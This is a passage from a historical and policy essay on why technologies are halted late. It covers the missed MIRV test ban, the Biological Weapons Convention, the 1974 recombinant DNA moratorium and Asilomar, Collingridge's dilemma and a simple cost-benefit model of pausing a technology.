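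The argument leaves out submarines, which are much harder to find than silos. Potter notes that by 1969 the United States had 656 missiles at sea, enough for a devastating retaliatory strike even if it lost almost all its silos. The Soviet Union kept about three-quarters of its strategic force in silos and less than 15% at sea, so it had more to fear from American MIRVs than the United States had from Soviet ones.

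A ban would have been easiest to check before the test flights. Radars and other distant sensors could watch a missile release its warheads in flight, but once the missile was in its silo, somebody would have had to look inside the nose cone to tell whether it held one warhead or a dozen. The House subcommittee therefore placed the "point of no return" at the end of testing. Once one country had flown a MIRV often enough to trust it, the other would have to assume that deployment had begun, and respond. In the earlier notation, C would come with the last necessary test flight, even if no MIRV was yet in service.

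### The missed ban

President Lyndon Johnson authorised the American MIRV programme in January 1965. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based on American archives, shows that two years later State Department experts proposed a general ban on testing new weapons. Johnson and his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, seemed willing to ban MIRVs, but they kept the idea out of their preparations for talks with Moscow to avoid a fight with the military. The first MIRV flew on 16 August 1968. Less than a week later Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks Johnson had hoped to open that autumn did not take place.

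Richard Nixon became president in January 1969 but did not begin exploratory talks until November. Test flights continued in the meantime. By June the United States had flown seven Minuteman missiles with MIRVs, and it planned 21 more flights in the following year. In April Senator Edward Brooke had urged Nixon to propose an immediate moratorium on testing, and 113 members of the House backed similar resolutions. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that a moratorium would limit his options. In October the House subcommittee warned that the opportunity was "fast slipping away", though it found no firm evidence that either side had passed the point of no return. It nonetheless advised against a congressional resolution and left the matter to the negotiators.

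The chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, wanted both countries to "stop where we are" by freezing the number of missile launchers and giving up both MIRVs and anti-missile defences. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Wheeler (1969), in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, objected to an early halt in testing. He argued that it would give the Soviet Union much of what it wanted before any treaty, and so a reason to prolong the talks. It would also stop test flights of the Polaris A3, which carried most of the submarine force's warheads. As further evidence, he cited the nuclear test moratorium, which the Soviet Union had ended without warning in 1961. By his count, it then carried out 113 tests within a year.

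Wheeler also doubted that the United States could detect every kind of MIRV test. Witnesses had told the House subcommittee that the Soviet Union might release only one warhead in a test, fly missiles over its interior, or hide the warheads in a cloud of metal strips that would confuse radar. The subcommittee wanted additional agreements on how to conduct future launches. In 1970, Kissinger's own scientific advisers and a government committee under John McCloy, a former senior official, concluded that the United States could safely monitor a ban without inspectors. They had the better case, because the American programme allowed for 28 flights of a single type of missile, and concealing a whole series would have been far harder than concealing one flight.

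In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a nonbinding resolution that, according to the Congressional Record (1970), proposed a mutual and verified freeze on deploying new strategic weapons. That month Nixon offered the Soviet Union a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with on-site inspections, but no ban on producing them. The Soviet delegation offered a ban on production and deployment, without inspections or any limit on testing. Each side's offer left it free to do what it still needed to do. The Americans had nearly finished testing and could have stockpiled MIRVs, while the Soviets had yet to begin testing and could have caught up. Kieninger argues that Kissinger included the inspections to make sure that Moscow would refuse. Smith wrote, in a passage reproduced in Michael Krepon's Stimson Center essay, that a cynic might suspect the two governments of secretly cooperating to keep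 their MIRVs.

The United States completed its tests of multiple warheads in the summer of 1970. Potter dates the first deployment to the middle of that year and Kieninger to 1971 or 1972, but the end of testing mattered more than either date, because a test ban would then have left the United States with a proven weapon and the Soviet Union without one. Moscow would consider only a complete ban, which nobody could verify without inspectors.

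The agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), signed in May 1972, limited missile launchers and restricted each country to two anti-missile sites, but did not limit MIRVs. The United States had officially justified building MIRVs as a way to overwhelm Soviet anti-missile defences, and it continued to deploy them even though the agreements now kept those defences very small. Pentagon planners had also wanted MIRVs since the early 1960s as a cheap way to hit more targets, and Kissinger counted on them to offset the growing number of Soviet missiles.

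The American lead was short. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Its missiles were larger than the American ones and could carry more. Smith's agency had seen the danger in 1969, when it calculated that 400 large Soviet missiles might one day carry 3,200 warheads. By 1973 Kissinger was proposing that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own, a position he privately called too cynical to put forward without embarrassment. In November 1974 the two countries provisionally agreed to allow each side 1,320 missiles with MIRVs. Kissinger told reporters soon afterwards that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" in 1969 and 1970. Krepon rejects this excuse in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on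 MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), arguing that everyone involved knew what would follow.

### Was a ban ever possible?

William Hyland, a close associate of Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of the first SALT negotiations. But he doubted that Nixon could have imposed a MIRV ban and tight limits on anti-missile defences on the Pentagon, and then persuaded the Soviets to agree. The military had built its plans around MIRVs before they worked. The Defense Department intended to put them on about half its Minuteman missiles and most of its missile submarines, and Wheeler wrote in 1969 that American forces would not be adequate without them. The military's commitment to MIRVs had become hard to reverse within a year of the first working demonstration, and probably before it.

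Soviet interests were no easier to reconcile with a freeze. Moscow rejected an American freeze proposal in 1964 because it was behind, and it avoided serious talks while it was catching up. By Potter's count, the Soviet Union had 858 intercontinental missiles in mid-1968, 1,028 in mid-1969 and 1,299 in mid-1970, while the United States had 1,054 throughout. The Soviet Union drew level in about the middle of 1969, and American testing ended a year later. A freeze would therefore have suited both countries for about a year, if at all.

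Smith's freeze would have banned mobile missiles, but the Soviet Union authorised work on a new one in July 1969, according to *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021). The Soviet delegation did not raise MIRVs at the first talks in Helsinki, though Smith thought it might have been waiting for the Americans to do so. In a memoir quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, blamed Washington for demanding inspections that it knew Moscow could not accept.

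Nobody can settle the question, because Nixon forbade Smith to present his proposal. The Soviet Union would probably have refused it or bargained for changes that the Pentagon rejected. But the United States would have lost very little by making the offer in the spring of 1969, because it led in the technology, could have watched for Soviet test flights, and could have resumed its own after a few months. Even a modest chance of avoiding thousands of Soviet warheads was worth that delay.

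Potter argued in 1977 that it was not too late for a ban, and favoured banning MIRVs on land-based missiles, where they were most dangerous. He was partly right, because whether a ban was still possible depended on Soviet secrecy as well as on the weapon, and that secrecy eased in the late 1980s. A 1991 treaty allowed inspectors to check how many warheads a missile carried. A 1993 treaty to remove MIRVs from all land-based missiles never entered into force. By then both countries had lived for almost two decades with the danger that a test ban might have prevented.

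### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, eight days after the SALT talks opened in Helsinki, Nixon gave up biological weapons. He ordered American stocks destroyed, limited research to defence, and did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living organisms make.

Warnings about biological weapons went back decades. A 1925 treaty had banned their use in war, and the Japanese army had spread plague in Chinese towns in the early 1940s. Yet the weapons, unlike MIRVs, never became entrenched in American strategy. Commanders thought them slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's advisers also saw that germs could give poor countries a cheap way to kill many people, so a strong country had more to gain from a general ban than from its own stockpile.

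Diplomats agreed on a treaty quickly once the Soviet Union accepted, in 1971, Britain's 1968 proposal to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It entered into force in March 1975, after the US Senate delayed ratification during a dispute over whether an older treaty covered tear gas and herbicides.

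The convention did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch had refused to accept such an arrangement for atomic bombs. Trager (2022) explains in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that some powerful countries considered biological weapons less effective than other weapons they had, so monitoring seemed less essential. Chemical weapons looked more useful on the battlefield, and the later convention banning them provides for monitoring. Inspecting biological research would have been difficult in any case, because the purpose of the work matters more than the equipment.

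The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official sponsors. In 1973 and 1974, before the convention entered into force, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but the convention gave it no right to visit the plant. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

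Negotiators finished the Biological Weapons Convention quickly because they did not insist on verification, but the lack of verification also allowed the Soviet Union to violate the convention and expand its programme for more than fifteen years. The convention may also have made Western governments less watchful. It did not end the American programme, which Nixon had already stopped.

However, Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, count the ban among the most successful arms agreements despite its violators. Trager observes that Syria is the only state that has recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and that scientists can't openly admit to working on them. He concedes that nobody can be sure how many countries would have built such weapons without the convention. But demanding inspectors would very probably have deadlocked the negotiations,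 as it did in the test ban talks. The Soviet programme would still have continued, and other governments could have started their own without breaking any promise.

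## 1973 to 1979: the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments

While the Soviet Union was secretly setting up Biopreparat, biologists in the United States began to worry about experiments that were not meant to produce weapons. They had learned to join genes from different organisms and copy the combined DNA in bacteria. In July 1974 eleven of them asked colleagues around the world to put off the experiments that looked most dangerous. Researchers complied, although no accident had happened and no government had ordered a halt.

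### Tumour genes in a gut bacterium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists assemble from two or more sources. Restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular sequences, can leave short "sticky" ends, so two pieces cut by the same enzyme will attach to each other. To copy a foreign gene, biologists splice it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria reproduce along with their own, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The gene is then copied as the bacterium multiplies. By 1974 researchers had done this with genes from toads and fruit flies.

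The bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli*, strains of which live in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had joined DNA from SV40, a monkey tumour virus, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. When Berg described this work at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about eighty people stayed up until midnight discussing the hazards of genetic engineering, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Robert Pollack, a colleague at Cold Spring Harbor, feared that the hybrid DNA might get into *E. coli* and endanger laboratory workers. Berg had not planned to put it into bacteria, but could not be certain that the staff were safe. He then stopped that line of work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

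If bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes settled in people's intestines and spread, more people might get cancer. *E. coli* also exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. If those bacteria picked up a resistance gene added in the laboratory, antibiotics might no longer cure the infections. Many of the researchers taking up the technique were biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned the precautions that were routine for microbiologists.

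### The letters of 1973 and 1974

By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a plasmid with genes for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline into *E. coli*, and the genes worked there. That June, a majority of attendees at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The conference's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote that some hybrid DNA molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a committee to study the problem but did not propose a halt to the experiments.

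The academy gave the job to Berg. Other laboratories were by then asking for plasmids, and some planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled in Time's *Doomsday*. In April 1974 Berg's committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and agreed to call for a temporary ban.

The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July and is known as the Berg letter. In it, the committee asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other was linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. Researchers could still splice ordinary animal genes into bacteria, but the committee asked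 them to think carefully first, because animal cells contain sequences resembling those of some tumour viruses.

The signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt would prevent some worthwhile experiments. The halt would last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or had adequate means of preventing the molecules from spreading. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such work, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines. It called for an international meeting early in 1975, so researchers who stopped knew roughly when their colleagues would reconsider the halt.

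Some scientists thought the hazards were too small to justify stopping the experiments. Herzog and Parson report that everyone observed the moratorium anyway, but they rely largely on Berg's own accounts, and nobody inspected the laboratories.

### Asilomar

On 24 February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast to decide whether to resume the experiments. They had gathered because of the dangers, but Alexander Capron, who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that participants "were mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work".

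Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed to rank experiments by estimated risk and require stronger containment for riskier ones. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels. Minimal-risk work needed only ordinary clinical laboratory precautions, such as wearing a coat and not eating at the bench. High-risk work needed airlocks, showers on leaving, and treatment of the exhaust air. Participants also wanted a biological barrier, using bacteria and plasmids altered so that they could hardly multiply outside the laboratory.

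Most experiments, including work with tumour viruses, could resume on these terms. Participants kept the halt on experiments with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, with toxin genes, and with cultures of more than ten litres that might make harmful products. They set strict precautions at first and expected to relax them as knowledge improved.

It is doubtful that the conditions in the Berg letter had been met. Participants found the hazards extremely difficult to evaluate, and the special strains of *E. coli* were still under development. The participants lifted most of the moratorium based on a plan for containment. A minority strongly opposed this, and some scientists and officials considered it a blunder.

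### Federal guidelines and a city's moratorium

A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar scheme into detailed rules. When its chairman reported in December 1975 that the work was finished, the agency's new director, Donald Fredrickson, insisted on a public hearing. The NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976 and described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (National Institutes of Health, 1976). The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

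Laboratories with NIH money had to follow the guidelines. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, and most companies complied voluntarily. Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* explains that NIH did not wait to complete an environmental impact statement because the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". Everyone had respected the voluntary arrangement in 1974, but it was weakening within two years.

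On the evening the guidelines came out, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on the experiments at Harvard and MIT. The city council then asked the universities to suspend work at the P3 and P4 levels for three months, and later extended this local moratorium. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that a citizens' review board met twice a week that autumn and questioned scientists, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules. In February 1977 the city let the research proceed but required a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal guidelines.

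Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that such local rules helped the biotechnology industry operate around Boston, which now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies anyway, but the rules clearly did not drive them off.

Fredrickson thought the federal guidelines needed revision within six months. Specialists in infection thought it unlikely that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could become an epidemic germ, but few of them had helped to write the rules. The NIH had also failed to include a procedure for changing them. Hearings, lawsuits and departmental reviews took up the next two years, and the revised guidelines did not take effect until 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments and eased containment for others. In January 1980 the NIH relaxed the rules again for some work with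 K-12, which about 80% of studies used (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). In July 1981 it exempted K-12 research altogether. Its advisers nevertheless voted 17 to 3 in 1982 to keep the remaining rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

### Why it was quick

The Berg letter came thirteen months after the Gordon Conference warning, whereas the partial ban on nuclear tests came nine years after Castle Bravo. Only a few laboratories had mastered the technique, and others depended on them for plasmids. The NIH funded the vast majority of the research and could withdraw the money. The signatories of the 2023 open letter on pausing AI could not rely on a funder with that power.

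A scientist who stops alone may lose a discovery to a rival. A collective halt removes most of that risk if the others can be trusted to observe it, and several of the leading competitors signed the Berg letter. The moratorium covered only some experiments, so laboratories could keep working.

No industry existed to defend the work. The Asilomar organisers could write in 1975 that recombinant DNA had no practical application yet, but commercial interests were already forming. According to Cobb's *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), Berg was horrified to learn a few weeks before the meeting that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb, a historian of genetic engineering, thinks that if the news had come out before the meeting, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to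 get rich. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent engineered organisms.

The five dates therefore fall in an unusual order. Pollack's objection came before Berg's 1972 publication, and the public warning followed in June 1973, at about the time of the first gene-cloning experiments. The decision to halt came in July 1974 and the federal rules in June 1976, when the technology had barely begun to become entrenched. In the earlier notation, E came early because the people who had to be persuaded, unlike Grünenthal and the Pentagon, were raising the alarm themselves and were willing to act on a conjecture.

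### What the moratorium was for

Herzog and Parson studied twelve moratoria, seven from diplomacy and five from science and technology. They sorted them by whether they served to manage a risk, take a stand on principle or help parties bargain. A risk-management moratorium has to cover the dangerous work without blocking the research needed to assess it, and the conditions for ending it must be strict enough to win outsiders' trust. In a conflict of principle, opponents consider the activity wrong whatever its risks, so reassuring evidence does not satisfy them. The moratorium on commercial whaling was partly a stand on principle. In 1990 the whaling commission's scientists reported that hunters could sustainably take whales from some stocks, but the member states kept the moratorium. A bargaining moratorium protects the parties' interests while they negotiate. In 1997 the United States stopped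 leasing oil tracts in an unallocated part of the Gulf of Mexico until it reached an agreement with Mexico, and the two countries concluded a boundary treaty in 2000.

Few moratoria serve only one purpose throughout, and Herzog and Parson place just over half of their cases wholly in one category. They classify the recombinant DNA moratorium as a clear and highly effective case of risk management. They contrast it with the later dispute over experiments that make viruses more dangerous, in which outsiders found the scientists' controls too permissive.

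They also observe that researchers may support a moratorium to keep control of their field and prevent stricter rules. Cobb believes that this fear influenced the Asilomar meeting, where many participants would have preferred no new restrictions but expected the federal government to impose harsher ones. Self-interest and caution were both reasons to support containment, so we can't tell from the outcome which mattered more. The Berg letter is better evidence of real concern, because its signatories gave up experiments before any legislator had threatened them.

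Some critics objected on principle to altering what they saw as the code of life, and no containment measure could have satisfied them. Evidence about safety could end the moratorium because these critics had little say in the decision.

### Too narrow, or unnecessary

The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), complained that Asilomar dealt with "the means, not the ends". The organisers left out human genetic engineering and deliberate misuse. Another historian, Susan Wright, argues in Biosafety Now's *spineless again* that the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because the meeting was meant to support an earlier decision to have the NIH develop voluntary controls. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw a conflict of interest in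 letting the agency that funded most of the research also regulate it.

The most serious omission from the Asilomar discussions was biological weapons. Participants assumed that the new convention had dealt with them, yet members of the Soviet delegation were involved in their country's secret weapons programme. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, suggests that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against such weapons, would have added to the discussion had he attended. A debate might have made Western scientists more alert, but it would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme, which the government was already hiding from the other parties to the convention.

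A narrow agenda also made a decision possible in 1975. In February 2025, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. They discussed weapons, artificial intelligence, the release of engineered organisms, and "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. They produced 27 statements, each needing support from only about a tenth of those present. Cobb, who attended, points out that the 1975 meeting had one limited aim, which a vote could achieve. Leaving the larger questions out of a four-day meeting was defensible, but people then had to discuss them elsewhere, and few places did so as thoroughly as Cambridge.

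The claim that scientists forestalled legislation is partly right. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills in 1977 and 1978, including one for a total moratorium, and none reached the floor. Scientists lobbied hard against them, but Congress was also divided over how strict to be and whether to override local rules. In May 1977, a federal committee concluded that only a statute could extend the guidelines to all research in the country. Without one, the government relied largely on voluntary compliance by companies, which were the most likely to grow the large cultures that had worried the Asilomar participants. The lack of a law did little damage because the danger turned out to be small.

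At the 50th anniversary of the 1975 meeting, the historian Luis Campos, one of the anniversary's organisers, said the meeting had become a "mythical sort of event" (Central Florida Public Media, *50 years after a seminal conference big questions about biotechnology remain*, 2025). *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) likewise finds that the meeting's legacy lies less in particular rules than in the model of scientists governing themselves. That model leaves out much of what happened. Scientists stopped the experiments without outside help, but by 1976 they needed the NIH to keep the rules in place. *Issues in Science and Technology* calls the biologists' self-policing a small part of a longer negotiation with the public, which understates the importance of the Berg letter.

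Other critics thought the halt was unnecessary. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the Berg letter but heckled at Asilomar, saying that nobody could measure the risks. According to Herzog and Parson, millions of experiments since then have caused no hazardous incident. The first few years are limited evidence that the work was safe, because researchers worked under strict containment and avoided the most dangerous experiments. The record after 1981, when most of the work no longer fell under the guidelines, is better evidence that the original fear was exaggerated.

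Some of that exaggeration was avoidable, since specialists in infection could have told the molecular biologists more about K-12 in 1974. But the moratorium held up two types of experiment for seven months, a reasonable delay when nobody could rule out that they would spread cancer genes. The longer delay came from the guidelines, which hardly changed for thirty months after their release. Fredrickson spent between a third and a half of his working hours on the controversy from 1976 to 1978. He thought it had seriously obstructed research, but that scientists facing another uncertain risk should again start by pausing.

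## 1980 onward: explanations of why control comes late

The biologists who raised the alarm in 1974 could stop the work themselves, but governments usually have to act against a technology that others already make and use. The best-known explanation of why governments act late is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Other writers have since disputed parts of his argument, and economists have worked out when it is better to wait for more information before a technology spreads. The European Environment Agency's histories of asbestos and other hazards provide a way to test these ideas.

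### Collingridge's dilemma

People can prevent a technology from doing harm only if they know about the harm and can still change the technology. Collingridge argued that both conditions seldom hold at once: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) reconstructs the argument from its main example, the car. In 1908 manufacturers and lawmakers could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but they could not foresee air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see those effects, but changing the car had become slow and expensive.

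Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the information problem. In standard decision theory, people weigh each possible outcome by its probability, but he argued that nobody can list the possible outcomes of a new technology. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he assumed that people will make mistakes and should plan to find and correct them.

The power problem arises because technologies come to depend on one another. People build roads, filling stations and suburbs around the car, so anyone who wants to change the car has to change those too. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out several other obstacles that Collingridge described and later writers tend to overlook. Competing firms or countries concentrate on improving the same technology and stop exploring alternatives. Experts whose employers have a stake in a technology shield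 it from criticism. Large projects with long lead times, such as nuclear power stations and irrigation schemes, take years to correct if they turn out to be mistakes.

A technology's supporters can also create the demand that seems to justify it. Collingridge called one version of this the "hedging circle". Electricity planners fear shortages more than surpluses, so they forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, which makes the forecast look right. Investing in efficiency or smaller plants then looks riskier than building another large one.

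His remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. In such a decision, people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does little damage before they fix it. In practice this means preferring small units to a few very large ones, choosing options with low fixed costs, keeping several alternatives in use, and monitoring a technology for as long as people use it.

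Genus and Stirling complain that researchers constantly cite Collingridge's dilemma but rarely engage with his remedy. They also stress the remedy's political side. Collingridge thought that learning by trial and error required different interest groups to share power, each with a veto. But he did not explain how to identify the people a technology would affect or how to give them real influence. Genus and Stirling acknowledge that his preference for small steps fits badly with problems such as climate change, which call for large changes quickly. Giving every group a veto would also let a technology's makers block any attempt to halt it.

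Croy's main objection is that corrigibility costs money, and Collingridge gave no way to decide how much of it to pay for. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Someone who knows nothing about the future has no reason to prefer a flexible design, because the mistakes it guards against may be trivial. Even a little knowledge takes a decision-maker out of the dilemma as Collingridge stated it. Croy thinks people have such partial knowledge of most technologies. Engineers could predict far more about the electric car in 1990 than their predecessors could about the petrol car in 1908. He recommends developing some corrigible options without insisting that every technology be corrigible. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, add that Collingridge was vague about what counts as "early" and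 "late", and that taking his criteria seriously might stop the development of new technologies altogether.

Croy is right that Collingridge exaggerated our ignorance. The Chicago scientists predicted a nuclear arms race before the first test explosion, and analysts described the danger of missiles with multiple warheads six years before the first such missile flew. In both cases people knew enough to act early in the technology's development, but the governments did not want to.

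### Risks that are easier and harder to control

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson argues that knowledge and control vary separately from case to case, so strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. For example, engineers struggle to calculate every way a nuclear reactor or an airliner could fail, but there are few reactors, aircraft designs are highly standardised, competent organisations run both, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle.

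Control is harder when the danger depends mainly on how people choose to use a technology. Smartphones affect road safety and teenagers' social lives, but a regulator trying to prevent those effects has to influence the behaviour of millions of users. Parson also warns about names such as "nanotechnology" and "artificial intelligence" that cover many different activities. A law aimed at everything under one name may forbid harmless work and miss dangerous work, and researchers can often evade it by changing their methods slightly.

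Parson calls his examples of good management contestable. A few decades without disaster may not be long enough to judge the risk of a rare catastrophe, and a regulator who always catches up late will succeed only if the damage is reversible. For powerful new technologies, he would let regulators act on weaker evidence and restrict some research early, provided they could tighten or loosen the rules as they learned more. His example is the gene-editing kit, which cost about $200 when he wrote. Once thousands of hobbyists own one, a government can do little except hope that nothing goes wrong. He concedes that his proposal raises questions of democratic legitimacy, because it would give technical agencies some of the power that legislatures now hold.

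### Why technologies become hard to stop

Economists attribute part of entrenchment to increasing returns, meaning that each new adopter makes a technology more attractive to the next. The economist Brian Arthur identified four causes. Factories with high fixed costs make each unit more cheaply as output grows. Producers learn from experience. Buyers and suppliers become more confident that the product will last. Some products, such as telephones, are more useful when more people have them. Increasing returns can cause lock-in, where an early lead, perhaps gained by luck, keeps a technology dominant even though a better one exists.

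The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economist Paul David argued that QWERTY had survived, although the rival Dvorak layout was faster, because typists had learned it and employers bought machines to suit them. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was weak, and that some of it came from tests involving the layout's inventor. They later argued that lock-in is a real failure only if people could have known about the better choice at the time and switching would have been worth the cost. Club Troppo's *Ideas that might not matter* (2012) argues similarly that electric cars did well at first but lost to petrol because batteries were expensive, stored too little energy and took too long to charge. Electric cars have since sold in the millions as batteries improved, which supports this account, though subsidies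 and emissions rules also helped.

Liebowitz and Margolis's objection is a good answer to the claim that markets often pick the wrong product, but it is weaker against the claim that technologies become hard to halt. Even if the petrol engine won on merit, giving it up will be expensive for a country full of petrol stations and mechanics.

Lobbying adds to the delay because the losers from a halt are usually few and easy to identify, while the beneficiaries are scattered. Suppose a ban would cost five firms £20 million each and benefit ten million people by £20 each. The total benefit would be £200 million and the total cost £100 million, but each firm has good reason to hire lobbyists and hardly anyone will campaign for £20. The European Environment Agency adds that the costs of prevention usually come soon and the costs of inaction later. Some future victims do not yet know they have anything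 to lose. Workers may also side with their employer to protect their jobs.

Firms can also delay a halt by disputing the evidence. The European Environment Agency describes how American producers of beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons, hired public relations firms and "product defence" consultants to challenge evidence that the legal exposure limit did not protect workers from lung disease. When denial was no longer credible, the producers found a new argument for postponing a stricter limit. Experts warned of the health risks of leaded petrol in 1925, when an equally effective alcohol additive was available. For several decades afterwards, almost all the research came from the industry and scientists it paid. Independent researchers did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that people's bodies contained hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution.

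Such delays can occur without bad faith. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* also blames scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that an exposure causes harm. This habit makes sense in research, where a false claim can mislead other scientists for years, but it makes less sense in regulation, because people remain exposed while the evidence accumulates.

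### When a pause is worth its cost

Even a government that ignored lobbyists would have to decide whether to wait for more information. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible decision is worth less than it seems if better information is on the way, because it removes the chance to act on that information. The value of keeping that chance is called option value. A planner who ignores it will make irreversible decisions too readily, such as building on wild land.

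Suppose a government can pause a technology for one period, losing benefits worth b = 10. The technology has a chance p = 0.2 of causing serious harm, which will cost L = 200 if nobody stops the technology. Stopping it after it has spread would cost S. The pause has a chance q of revealing whether the technology is harmful.

If the government does not pause and the technology turns out to be harmful, it must either stop it late or put up with the harm, whichever is cheaper. The expected loss is p × min(S, L). A pause costs b and prevents that loss only if it reveals the danger. Pausing therefore pays when

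q × p × min(S, L) > b

If S is above 200, the government would rather live with the harm than stop the technology late, so the smaller figure is 200. A pause that is certain to give the answer (q = 1) saves 1 × 0.2 × 200 = 40 on average, well above its cost of 10. If q is only 0.2, the pause saves 8 and is not worth it. The pause breaks even at q = 0.25. Repeating the weaker pause until it gives an answer would not be worth it either, because it would take five periods on average and cost 50 to save 40.

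Now suppose that S, the cost of stopping late, is only 30. Even a pause that is certain to show whether the technology is harmful then saves just 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the government should let the technology spread and stop it later if necessary. An early pause is valuable mainly because entrenchment makes a late halt expensive. By the same arithmetic, a design that followed Collingridge's remedy and reduced S from more than 200 to 20 would cut the expected loss from 40 to 4, so it would be worth up to 36 in extra costs.

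The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Everyone observes the pause. If rivals carry on, the harm may happen anyway.
- The government can abandon a harmful technology after the pause at no further cost.
- S includes any damage done before a late halt. Grünenthal could withdraw thalidomide cheaply, but by then thousands of children had been harmed.
- The technology is promising enough that the government would allow it if it learned nothing more. Otherwise the government should refuse it outright.
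- The government cares only about average losses and gives future losses the same weight as present ones.

The formula also needs values for p, L, S and q, so it is open to Croy's objection that nobody can choose sensibly without some ability to predict. Of these, q is often the hardest to estimate. A laboratory test may settle a question in months, but a short pause will reveal little about a disease that takes forty years to appear. Some harms show up only after many people have used a product. The biologists at Asilomar had learned little about the hazards of recombinant DNA during their seven-month pause, but they lost little by pausing and used the time to design containment, a benefit that the formula leaves out.

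### Asbestos in Britain

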